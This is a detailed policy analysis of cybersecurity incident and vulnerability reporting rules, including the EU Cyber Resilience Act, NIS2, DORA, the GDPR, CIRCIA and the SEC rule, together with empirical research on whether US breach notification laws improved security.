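A regulator who wanted to challenge the delay would need to know when the evidence arrived. When the platform opened, it did not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act. Manufacturers had to prove the date from their own records. The platform also set the second deadline at 48 hours after the early warning. If a company filed its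 warning two hours after becoming aware, the platform would mark its notification overdue from hour 50, although the law allows 72. In October ENISA said it would correct the calculation in a later release. Reporting both the date the evidence arrived and the date the assessment ended would take each manufacturer a minute and let regulators see how long triage takes.

Shared components raise a different problem, because one flaw can be present in hundreds of products. The maker of a finished product must report the flaw if attackers exploit it in that product, even if someone else wrote the faulty code. It does not have to report if attackers cannot reach the code in its product or have not exploited it there. One flaw in a popular library could therefore lead to a single report or several hundred. Each manufacturer has to judge quickly whether attackers have exploited the flaw in its own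 product, and Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to make sure their supplier contracts require early notice of flaws.

The reporting duty also covers unsupported products, so a manufacturer that stopped updating a router years ago must still report if it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. The CRA does not require manufacturers to search their old product lines, and ENISA's FAQ confirms that they need not report exploitation they already knew of before 11 September 2026. Reports about unsupported products may be among the most valuable to authorities, because no patch is coming and the only useful advice is to unplug the device.

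The Act has lighter rules for open-source projects. Stewards, organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, must report from 11 December 2027, and only as far as they take part in developing the product. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, says in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) that the final guidance left unclear whether an organisation that gives only incidental support counts as a steward. The Act does not cover volunteers who publish code without any commercial activity.

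This spares people like curl's maintainers another reporting deadline, but it leaves a gap. A manufacturer that finds attackers exploiting a library inside its product must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Its duty to tell the library's maintainer, who is best placed to fix the flaw for everyone, doesn't begin until December 2027. Most manufacturers will presumably tell the maintainer anyway, because they need the fix.

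### Whether the trigger rewards not looking

Any reporting duty that starts when a company learns of a problem gives some advantage to companies that avoid learning. The advantage is larger when the company controls the evidence. Under a discovery trigger, a company can avoid reporting flaws by not scanning its code. Exploitation is harder to avoid learning about because it happens on other people's systems, and they often notice. Addleshaw Goddard points out that a customer complaint, a distributor's message or a media report starts the clock just as the manufacturer's own discovery does.

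Article 15 adds to this outside pressure by allowing anyone to tell a CSIRT about an exploited flaw, which the CSIRT must then report to the manufacturer without undue delay. A manufacturer told this way can hardly claim it did not know. In October the platform could not yet take voluntary reports, so people had to contact a national CSIRT directly, and few customers are likely to know that they can.

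Manufacturers still control much of the evidence. Suppose one router maker collects crash data from its devices and confirms six exploited flaws in a year, while a competitor collects none and hears of two from customers. The first files three times as many reports and may look less safe. The CRA reduces this disadvantage because reports are confidential and filing one does not by itself increase liability. But the fine for failing to report, up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, applies only to exploited flaws the company knows about.

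The reporting duty probably discourages monitoring only a little, because each report takes hours of work but doesn't cost money or damage the company's reputation. The CRA's separate ban on selling products with known exploitable flaws, which takes effect in December 2027, is more likely to affect how hard companies look for flaws, since the Commission's March draft allows a manufacturer's own tests to count as a source of knowledge.

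For the sales ban, the same draft says a manufacturer should be regarded as knowing of an exploitable flaw once it appears in a public database, even if nobody at the company has read the entry. This gives constructive knowledge a date that nobody can dispute. The Commission did not extend this remedy to reporting. If it did, a manufacturer would be treated as aware no later than the day an official list named its product as under attack. The authorities would often know about the attack by then, so the report itself would add little. The rule would still be worth having because manufacturers must also notify users after becoming aware, and because it would end arguments about when an inattentive company should have noticed.

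### What a government can do with unfixed flaws

Anyone who receives a report about an unfixed flaw could use it for attack as well as defence. This risk is greatest under China's rules, which since 1 September 2021 have required makers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them, even if nobody has exploited them. The rules also bar people from sharing information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

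*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, used public documents to trace where the reports go. It found that the ministry shares them with the national computer emergency centre, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* linked a rise in previously unknown flaws used by China-based attackers to the first full year of the rules. *Sleight of Hand* provides strong evidence that the intelligence service could use the reports. Microsoft's evidence is the timing, and Chinese hacking groups were also growing more skilled for other reasons. Neither publication identifies a particular flaw that a manufacturer reported and the state then used.

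The Log4Shell case suggests how such a duty can affect people it does not cover. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found this very dangerous flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in a vast number of programs, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the library, which was the correct step under CVD. Chinese media reported in December that the ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly. Alibaba had not made Log4j, so the 48-hour duty on manufacturers did not plainly apply, but other Chinese companies could see that the ministry expected to be told first.

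The European debate was about a narrower duty, to report flaws that were being exploited. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act would have made manufacturers report these flaws to ENISA within 24 hours, even with no fix available. In October 2023, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter to legislators. They argued that governments would gain a running list of unpatched software that intelligence agencies could misuse and criminals could steal, and that early disclosure would interfere with researchers' work with vendors. They asked the legislators either to drop the requirement or to have manufacturers report within 72 hours after a fix became public, and to ban authorities from using the reports for surveillance or attack.

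Parliament and the member states reached a deal about two months later and kept the 24-hour deadline. They answered part of the objection. The national CSIRT now receives the report alongside ENISA and can hold it back from other countries, good-faith research is exempt, and information about flaws without a fix must be shared under strict protocols with those who need it. They did not accept the proposal to wait for a fix because, according to the preamble, most products are on sale throughout the EU and an exploited flaw in one threatens the whole market. Articles 14 to 17 contain no ban on offensive use.

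The trigger limits the danger more than any of these safeguards do. Google's threat intelligence team counted about 90 flaws in 2025 that attackers exploited before a fix was available. If each took a month to fix, the platform would hold seven or eight at a time. Under a European version of China's rule, it would have held thousands, since Anthropic alone had reported 4,458 flaws with no known fix by November. Each flaw reported under the EU rule is also one that at least one attacker already has. The full description is required only in the final report, after a fix or workaround exists.

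Even a general description can be enough for an attacker, and the Commission acknowledged this when it set out when a CSIRT may delay passing on a report, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026). A delay can last only as long as strictly necessary, and the CSIRT must tell ENISA at once, with its reasons and an expected date for sharing. Its main grounds are these:

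- Sharing would create more risk than benefit, and limits on who may read the report would not solve the problem. This may be so when the manufacturer expects to release a fix shortly, or when the CSIRT is acting as intermediary in a CVD case and the parties have not agreed to disclosure.
- The report would let even an unskilled attacker build a working exploit without further research. The CSIRT can then wait until an effective measure, such as an update or advice to users, is available.
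- Another country's CSIRT cannot keep the report safe because attackers have compromised it, it lacks resources or it runs outdated software. The delay then applies only to that CSIRT.
- An incident has compromised the platform itself.

ENISA normally receives the full notification. In particularly exceptional circumstances, such as when attackers have exploited the flaw in only one country, a manufacturer can mark its 72-hour notification so that ENISA receives only the general facts until the national CSIRT releases the rest.

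In a text adopted in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission called it rare for a notification to be enough to build an exploit. But a model that can find a flaw unaided will find it faster when told which product to search and what kind of mistake to look for. CSIRTs will probably have to withhold reports on that ground more often than the drafters expected, and each time they do, the countries that have not received the report lose the early warning that justified collecting it.

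Whether the early report is worth the risk depends on what authorities do before a fix exists. If attackers had struck the Dutch company's customers on Day 30 and the company had learned of it that day, the CRA would have required it to tell the CSIRT by Day 31. The experts' proposal would have given it until Day 53, three days after the update. In the 22 days between, a CSIRT could have told hospitals and power suppliers to take the program offline. The manufacturer could have told them too, and it knows who its customers are, but it has a commercial reason to soften the advice. If national CSIRTs have sent few such warnings by the time ENISA reports in 2028, early reporting will have brought little benefit, and the experts' later deadline would be the better rule.

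## Choosing how soon a report is due and what it must contain

Authorities can reasonably want incidents reported sooner than unfixed flaws, but victims know least about an incident in its first hours. Among the main EU and US rules, one can require a first report within four hours of a company classifying an incident, while another may not require one until weeks after the break-in.

### What each rule requires

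NIS2, an EU directive that member states write into their own law, covers essential and important services such as electricity, transport and hospitals. Providers must report an incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the provider, or considerable damage to others. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025 and replaces NIS2's reporting duty for them. These firms must report an incident once they have classified it as major, using thresholds for measures such as affected clients, downtime and cost. The GDPR covers almost anyone who holds personal data, and even a misaddressed email can be reportable if it puts someone at risk.

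In the United States, CIRCIA will cover critical infrastructure (about 316,000 organisations, by CISA's 2024 estimate), and the SEC's rule covers listed companies.

| Rule | First report | What it must contain | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours after awareness, to the CSIRT or another national authority | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries may feel the effects | 72 hours after awareness: severity, impact and any technical traces of the attacker. One month after that: root cause and remedies |
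| DORA | 4 hours after classification as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness, to the financial supervisor | Basic facts and the thresholds the incident crossed | 72 hours after the first report: attack method, systems and clients affected. One month after that: root cause and costs |
| GDPR | 72 hours after awareness, to the data protection authority | Nature of the breach, approximate numbers of people and records, likely consequences, remedies | Missing facts in phases, with no fixed date; a notice to the people affected if their risk is high |
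| CIRCIA | 72 hours after reasonable belief, to CISA; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Systems affected, dates, effect on operations and, where known, the flaw and the attacker's methods | A supplement whenever substantial new facts emerge, until the incident is over |
| SEC | Four business days after a decision that the incident is material, to the public | Nature, scope and timing; actual or likely material impact | An amendment within four business days of establishing a fact the first filing lacked |

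DORA and the SEC's rule both start a clock when the company makes a decision, so a company that decides slowly gets more time to report. The SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay". DORA sets a limit of 24 hours after the company becomes aware of the incident, but a company that classifies the incident later than that still gets four hours from the classification. DORA also creates an odd incentive to delay the first report, because the second is due within 72 hours of the first.

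### Where the rules stood in December 2026

The deadlines above for NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and the SEC's rule were all in force. The SEC does not appear to have changed its rule since adopting it in 2023, despite the banks' petition.

CIRCIA's reporting duty was still not in force. Congress passed the law in 2022, and CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed part of the delay to a shutdown at CISA's parent department. Mascellino found the rule still pending at the White House on 10 November, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Many commenters had asked for closer alignment with other federal rules. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*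 (2026), Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into that alignment, but nobody outside government can check this until the text is public.

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would lengthen the GDPR's reporting window to 96 hours. It would require a report to the data protection authority only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the threshold that already applies to notifying those people. The package would also create a single entry point, run by ENISA, where one submission could satisfy six laws, as Taylor Wessing's *The digital omnibus and incident reporting* explains.

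The Council, which represents EU governments, took the item off its agenda in June after a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by AAVIT, a Czech trade association. It settled its position on 21 October. *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), a Spanish analysis in Diario Sabemos, confirms that the governments kept the 96-hour deadline. They rejected the EU-wide entry point and want one in each country instead, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations cannot start until the Parliament settles its own position.

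Six governments, including those of France and Germany, had explained their opposition in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that national CSIRTs help victims as well as collect reports, that most organisations operate in only one or a few countries, and that a single store of every incident report would be a tempting target for attackers. The first two points are weaker for a bank or cloud provider working in fifteen countries, which would still have to report through fifteen entry points. The third is a serious objection, although each national store would have the same weakness on a smaller scale.

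Their proposal to align deadlines and templates first seems right, because a portal can forward a report to several authorities but can't make their definitions match. A compromise text from May (Council of the EU, 2026) would give the Commission six months after the law takes effect to report on common thresholds and deadlines, and countries 30 months to bring their entry points into use. If the final law keeps that schedule and takes effect in mid-2027, companies could be filing separate reports until the end of 2029.

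The 96-hour window would apply to GDPR notices but not to NIS2 notifications. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the Commission's proposal leaves NIS2's stages and deadlines alone. A German hospital that loses patient records can now have both reports due at 72 hours, but under the proposal they would be due a day apart. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a paper from the technology industry's lobby in Brussels, complains that fragmented timelines already make companies file premature updates. The extra day would give companies more time for the GDPR notice but make the fragmentation worse.

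### What an early report can achieve

The main argument for speed is that the same attacker is probably trying other organisations. Chris Butera of CISA, whom Mascellino quotes, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". That is true only if the authority learns how the attacker got in and passes it on. Even a one-day deadline is sometimes too slow. The thefts through MOVEit began around 27 May 2023, and the attackers had taken a great deal by the time the manufacturer published its warning on 31 May. A report on the first day would have helped later victims, but only if someone had noticed the first theft.

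Early reporting also helps the victim. Under NIS2, a CSIRT should answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage. For a regional hospital with two security staff, this help may be worth more than the hours spent on the form, though a large bank probably gains little from it.

Deadlines also make concealment harder to excuse. Uber hid the 2016 theft of data on 57 million people for a year and paid the attackers $100,000. American state laws already required notice. They did not prevent the concealment, but they gave the states a clear violation to pursue, and Uber paid them $148 million. In the EU, the Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for sending a GDPR notice 22 days late. Neither case shows how many companies still fail to report, because authorities learn only of the incidents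 that come to light.

### How good the early reports have been

Little research exists on the quality of reports, and much of it comes from regulators, law firms and security companies. Redscan, a British security company, obtained 182 breach reports through a freedom-of-information request. Organisations had sent them to the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in the year before the GDPR applied. The organisations took an average of three weeks to report a breach after discovering it, yet 93% either did not describe its impact or did not know it.

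These reports lacked detail even after three weeks, which weakens the usual objection that a short deadline produces thin reports. The law required less detail then, so some organisations may have known more than they reported. Still, the figures give little reason to expect that a fourth day would make many GDPR notices complete. Finding out what an intruder copied can take months.

The evidence of over-reporting is stronger. In the GDPR's first months, the ICO took about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and about a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that they did not need to report. In the first year it received around 14,000 reports and closed more than 12,000, of which only 17.5% required the organisation to act. In Ireland, about half of all notifications in 2024 concerned letters and emails sent to the wrong person. A misdirected medical letter can harm people,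 but the authority can rarely do much about it.

DLA Piper's annual survey counted an average of 443 breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2026, up from 363 the year before. If reading and logging each one took an hour, the work would occupy about a hundred people full-time. A longer window would reduce that workload only slightly, by giving some organisations time to find that nothing serious had happened. The higher threshold in the Digital Omnibus would reduce it much more. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in February 2026. With the higher threshold, however, authorities would see fewer of the small breaches that can reveal a careless organisation, and each organisation would judge its own risk.

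The SEC's rule has also produced thin reports. Paul Hastings, a law firm, reviewed 75 disclosures that 48 companies made in the rule's first year. Fewer than one in ten disclosures described a material impact, and about four in ten companies filed more than once on the same incident. In its first filing, in January 2024, Microsoft reported that state-backed attackers had read a small share of its corporate email. In March it added that the attackers had used what they found there to reach source code and internal systems.

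The four-day deadline can explain only part of this. It starts when a company decides that an incident is material, and several early filers reported out of caution without having decided that. In May 2024 the SEC's head of corporation finance asked companies to put those voluntary reports under a different heading, so that investors could tell them apart from reports of material incidents. Later filings are a fairer test of the deadline.

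### What a report costs

Official estimates of the time needed to report an incident are low. When American bank regulators introduced a 36-hour reporting rule in 2021, they estimated up to three hours of work per incident, including internal discussions. The Federal Trade Commission estimated about five hours for the breach notice it requires from other financial companies. Both figures cover a short notice but not the investigation behind it. An agency proposing a rule has reason to avoid a high estimate, while companies have reason to give one, and nobody seems to have published records of how long reporting actually takes.

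Duplicate requirements multiply the time spent on reporting, however long one report really takes. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal incident-reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. Three hours is a short time to spend on one report, but a company that owes five, each with its own definitions, has to work out separately for each one what it may leave out.

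### Why reporting in stages helps

Staged deadlines let an organisation warn quickly and give accurate details later, whereas a single deadline requires both at once. Under NIS2, the first warning doesn't include the number of victims or the cause, which the organisation reports once it knows them. The preamble to NIS2 also tells governments that reporting should not divert staff from handling the incident. The American bank rule requires even less in its notice, accepting a phone call or an email with no prescribed content.

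The GDPR lets organisations add facts in phases, but this is a weaker form of staged reporting because the 72-hour notice must still cover four subjects. An organisation that doesn't yet know how many people are affected has to estimate the number or explain why it can't.

Staged reporting suits authorities better than investors. An analyst at a CSIRT can set a vague warning aside until the next report arrives, but shareholders will trade on the first announcement and cannot undo the trade when the amendment comes. Listed companies therefore have a better case for waiting until management knows something worth announcing, which is roughly how the materiality trigger works.

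NIS2's early warning must say whether the attack was malicious and whether it might cross borders, but not how the attacker got in, which is what other organisations most need to know. If the responders already know that the intruder got in through a particular file-transfer program, they can name it in one line. A first warning containing only that line and a contact would be more useful than the present one and take no longer to write.

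Splitting a report into stages increases the number of filings without reducing duplication. Whether that matters depends on how busy the people answering the questions are.

### One intrusion under three regimes

Suppose an American payment company listed in New York has a licensed subsidiary in Frankfurt. At 9:00 on Monday 1 February 2027, the subsidiary's staff find an intruder in their systems. At 15:00 they classify the incident as major. By 9:00 on Tuesday they are reasonably certain that the intruder copied customers' account records, and on Wednesday the parent's management decides that the incident is material. DORA, the GDPR and the SEC's rule all apply, but no US state breach law does, because none of the customers are American.

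In the table below, the three hours for the first notice come from an estimate by American bank regulators, and the other hours are assumptions. Responders are the engineers who are also removing the intruder. Their column covers only questions that nobody else can answer.

| Filing | Due | All staff hours | Responders' hours | Responders' hours for ten intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA first report | Mon 1 Feb, 19:00 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
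| DORA intermediate report | Thu 4 Feb, 19:00 | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| GDPR notice to the authority | Fri 5 Feb, 9:00 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Letters to customers | Without undue delay; here Mon 8 Feb | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| SEC filing | Tue 9 Feb | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| DORA final report | Thu 4 March | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| GDPR follow-up | No fixed date; here Thu 4 March | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| SEC amendment, once the cost is known on 1 March | Fri 5 March | 8 | 1 | 10 |
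| Total | | 102 | 33 | 330 |

The company's four responders each work ten hours a day, for a total of 40. If containing the intrusion takes 100 hours, they would finish around midday on Wednesday. Only DORA's first report is due before then, and it takes two hours of work, which delays the team by about half an hour. The intermediate report and the GDPR notice take another 13 hours of work, but by then the responders have time to spare. At this scale, the complaint that reporting hinders the response is weak, even with eight filings.

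### Ten intrusions at once

Suppose that attackers get into ten of the subsidiary's systems on the same Monday, through different flaws, and that each intrusion meets the same thresholds at the same times. Containment alone would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working days. The responders have 160 hours between Monday and Thursday, and meeting every deadline up to 9:00 on Friday would take 150 of them, leaving ten hours to deal with the intrusions themselves.

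The first reports take 20 of those 150 hours. The other 130 go to the DORA intermediate reports and the GDPR notices, which are detailed and due around the third and fourth days. If the responders also met every later deadline, the last intruder would stay in the system about eight working days longer. If all the assumed hours were halved, reports would still take almost half the team's time in the first four days. In practice a sensible company would contain the intrusions first and file late or incomplete reports, so the authorities would get poor information and the company would violate the reporting rules.

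A 96-hour GDPR window would move that deadline to 9:00 on Saturday. The responders would gain Friday's 40 working hours, but the notices would take just as long to write. A common template could reduce that work. If the GDPR notice reused the DORA report and needed one new hour from the responders instead of five, the notices for ten intrusions would take them 40 fewer hours. Data protection authorities already accept one combined notice for similar breaches that happen close together. That would help if one flaw had let the attackers into all ten systems, but it doesn't help in this example.

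Postponing the detailed reports until ten days after awareness, while keeping the first one, would help most. In the first four days, responders would then spend 20 hours on reports and 140 hours dealing with the intruders, 14 times as many as under the present deadlines. The authorities would wait about a week longer for the attackers' technical traces, which is a loss if those traces could stop an attack elsewhere. The first report should therefore include how the attacker got in, if the company knows.

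## Whether breach notification laws improved security

Reporting takes hours that responders could spend on the intrusion. Those hours are easier to justify if the duty to report leads organisations to protect their systems better. The best evidence comes from the American states, which passed breach notification laws at different times between 2002 and 2018. Supporters of these laws often merge three claims. The evidence is reasonable for the first, that notices help victims; thin for the second, that the prospect of sending them makes companies invest in security; and almost absent for the third, that a shorter deadline strengthens both effects.

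### Identity theft after the laws passed

In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used identity theft reports that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They found that breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average.

Researchers could estimate the laws' effect because states adopted them at different times. California's law took effect in 2003, eight states followed in 2005 and 19 in 2006, and five still had no law at the end of 2009. Suppose reports rose by 10% in Ohio after its 2006 law and by 15% over the same period in Kentucky, which had none. The comparison suggests that Ohio's law held the increase down by about five percentage points, even though reports rose. Repeating this across 50 states and 16 half-years accounts for lasting differences between states and for nationwide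 trends.

The method assumes that reports in the two states would have followed parallel trends without the law. That would be doubtful if legislators had acted because identity theft was rising, but the researchers found that states with more identity theft did not pass laws earlier or faster.

The Commission received about 239,000 reports a year on average, so a 6.1% drop is roughly 14,600 fewer reports. A late draft by Romanosky and colleagues put the effect at 5.7%, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%, or about 4,100 to 23,400 reports. An estimated 8.9 million Americans suffered identity theft in 2005, but only 248,000 people reported to the Commission. If the laws prevented the same share of unreported thefts, they prevented more than half a million thefts a year in total.

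The estimate may be too high. Corporate breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so a 6.1% fall in all identity theft would mean the laws prevented more than a sixth of the thefts that began with a breach. Yet in one survey 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters, and fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people notified by ChoicePoint, a data broker, accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. Companies may also have improved their security, but the study cannot separate that effect from the effect of consumers acting on the notices.

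The result also depends on the years covered. When Romanosky and colleagues first presented the study in 2008, they found no significant effect. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found a fall in identity theft between 2005 and 2010 but none over the whole period from 2005 to 2019. The benefit may have faded as people got used to notification letters. It may also have become harder to detect, because by 2010 few states without a law were left to compare against, and national companies were often notifying customers in every state.

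### Which parts of the laws helped

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examined individual provisions of the laws, using the Commission's data from 2000 onwards. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier identity theft rates had followed a similar path. The table gives the paper's percentage estimates as reports a year, based on the 2002–2009 average of 239,000, so they can be compared with the earlier estimate.

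| Provision | Change in identity theft reports | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify victims | About 3–5% fewer | 7,200 to 12,000 fewer |
| Right of victims to sue | About 3–5% fewer | 7,200 to 12,000 fewer |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer | 24,000 fewer |
| Notice required even for encrypted data | About 10% fewer | 24,000 fewer |
| Notice required even when the risk is low | About 5% more | 12,000 more |

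Notifying a regulator therefore seems to help more than notifying victims alone. A regulator can investigate, recover money, and notice when the same company keeps losing data. But states often change several provisions in one amendment, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one.

The last row is the best available evidence of notice fatigue. Suppose a household will act on only one letter a year. If its only letter concerns a stolen social security number, it freezes its credit. If it gets five letters, four of them trivial, and picks one at random, it has a one-in-five chance of acting on the letter that matters. A more innocent explanation is that people who receive more letters become more aware of identity theft and report more of it. Kesari's data cannot rule this out because they count reports rather than thefts.

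### Whether companies patched sooner

Identity theft depends on thieves, banks and victims as well as companies, so it is an indirect measure of corporate security. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, measured the age of the software that runs a company's website, which the company controls. Web servers usually send their version number to every visitor, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, saves these numbers. He collected them for 213,810 American companies.

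To test California's law, he compared about 14,300 companies, inside and outside the state, that used Apache, then the most popular server program. The comparison ended in 2005, before the next state law could affect it much. Companies elsewhere with Californian customers also had to obey the law, so he chose restaurants, shops, clinics and other businesses with local customers, and left out the neighbouring states.

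California's companies ran software about ten days newer than they otherwise would have. The average age was 19 months, so this was an improvement of 1.7%, or 2.7% if every company that hid its version number was running the latest release. At companies with more than 250 employees, software was about a month and a half newer, an improvement of 7.9%.

These gains gave little protection. Murciano-Goroff found that companies with older software were more likely to suffer a publicised hack, with the odds rising by 18.5% for each 2.7-fold increase in the software's age. (He describes this as the effect of one extra month, but he measured age on a logarithmic scale.) By that estimate, software 1.7% newer would lower the odds of a hack by about 0.3%, and the larger companies' improvement would lower them by 1.4%.

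The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its law. Anything else that happened to California's companies at the time could explain the ten-day difference. A web server is also only one of the ways attackers can get into a company. Murciano-Goroff found no effect among users of Microsoft's server, but that server reveals only its major version, so his data would have missed most of its patches.

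Companies may respond more when the law exempts them from sending notices if they take a particular step. Murciano-Goroff cites research by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who found that hospitals encrypted more patient data where the law didn't require notice for the loss of encrypted records. However, Kesari found that identity theft fell in states that narrowed this exemption. Some companies may have relied on it even when the encryption protected nobody, for instance because the thief had also taken the key.

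### Why counts of breaches settle little

It is hard to tell from public breach counts whether the laws improved security, because the laws also changed how many breaches became public. Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and disclose 20. If a law then reduces breaches to 80 and companies disclose 60 of them, the public count triples even though security has improved.

Vaaler and Greenwood tried to allow for this by checking their results against types of breaches that federal agencies had recorded independently of the states. They used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's database of breaches, which covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019. They found no significant change in the number of breaches or stolen records after the laws, and described these results as precise estimates of no effect.

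The margins of error are wider than that description suggests. Their estimate for the number of breaches is compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 21% rise, and their estimate for stolen records with anything from a 71% fall to a fourfold rise. Ranges this wide could easily hide a modest improvement in security.

*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* also relies on the staggered dates of the laws but reports the opposite result, that companies suffered significantly fewer breaches afterwards. The companies covered were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls. Both studies could be right if large companies improved and small ones did not, since small companies weigh more heavily in state totals. Murciano-Goroff's finding of a larger effect at bigger companies fits this explanation.

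### What a breach costs a company

Legislators expected companies to improve their security for fear of losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers leave after a breach, using sales at 302 stores of Home Depot, the largest American home improvement retailer. In September 2014 the public learned that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers from the company. Customers with a rival store nearby could switch most easily, so the researchers compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not. They found no difference in sales in the 11 weeks after the announcement.

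This is weaker evidence than the paper's title implies. The margin of error allows for a fall in sales of up to 16%, although the estimate for customer visits is tighter and rules out a fall of much more than 5%. Home Depot took in $83 billion that year, so a 1% fall in sales would have cost it more than $800 million over a year, and the study could not have detected a fall that small. The study would also miss a loss of customers shared by both groups of stores. Still, Home Depot's managers do not seem to have feared a boycott, since their warning to investors covered legal and repair costs but not lost sales.

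Investors usually react only slightly to breach announcements. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Alessandro Acquisti and others, which found that share prices fell by 0.6% on the day of the announcement and soon recovered. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a temporary loss of $60 million.

These averages cover only the breaches that companies admitted. In a 2018 study, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld but outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and 3.6% after the withheld ones. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks, though part of the larger fall may be investors punishing the concealment. Nobody can study the attacks that stayed secret, so the extent of under-reporting is unknown.

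Other studies of listed companies reached different conclusions about how the laws affected shareholders. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, argue that the laws reduced shareholders' risk by pushing managers to take real steps against attacks. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, found a higher risk of sudden share-price crashes, which they attribute to managers hoarding bad news. These findings are compatible, since better security could lower the risk at most companies while managers at a few let bad news accumulate until it all came out at once.

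A breach can also leave a company with less money for repairs. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* reports that companies held more cash after the laws passed, and that breached companies cut investment. If those cuts included security spending, the penalty for a breach would have weakened their defences.

### What managers do before an announcement

Any delay before an announcement gives insiders a chance to trade on what they know. Chen, Hilary and Tian, in *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading*, found that insiders made larger profits from selling shares after states began to require disclosure. The increase was larger at companies with weak governance and smaller in states with stricter laws. An earlier version of the paper reports that companies under the stricter laws also increased their spending on cybersecurity. The results for stricter states suggest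 that managers respond to the consequences of breaking the rule, but those states may differ in other ways, such as having more active prosecutors.

Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, used insider share sales to test whether companies report the true date on which they discovered an incident. Across 250 serious incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021, insider sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before the reported discovery date and then returned to normal. Managers would have had no special reason to sell just before that date unless they already knew of the incident. Extra sales, averaging about $1 million, preceded the reported date in 24% of the incidents. The sellers avoided a loss of 4.8% over the next 180 days, or about $48,000 on $1 million of shares.

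The sales did not rise in the same way at similar companies without an incident, which makes coincidence unlikely. But the researchers could only infer the false dates. Some managers may have sold when they first saw signs of trouble, while the company honestly reported the date on which it confirmed an intrusion. The CRA has the same ambiguity, because a manufacturer counts as aware only after an initial assessment.

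### Whether a shorter window adds anything

Murciano-Goroff found evidence that notification laws led companies to patch sooner, but it comes from California's original statute, which set no fixed deadline and required notice "without unreasonable delay". Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones, but their measure of strictness was based on who had to report, what triggered the duty and whether victims could sue, not on the number of days allowed. So neither study shows what effect a shorter deadline would have.

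Lin and She come closest to testing fixed deadlines. They found that companies were more likely to misreport the discovery date when they faced a disclosure deadline, and when the incident was severe. Companies suspected of misreporting also tended to file near the end of the time allowed and to describe their repairs in more detail. Lin and She interpret the misreporting as a way to gain time to fix the problem. If a state allows 30 days and a company reports a discovery date ten days later than the real one, it has 40 days in practice, and the regulator's records still show that it complied.

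Strong internal controls and a high risk of lawsuits made misreporting less likely. Checking discovery dates against the company's system logs may therefore do more to speed up notices than shortening the deadline by a week.

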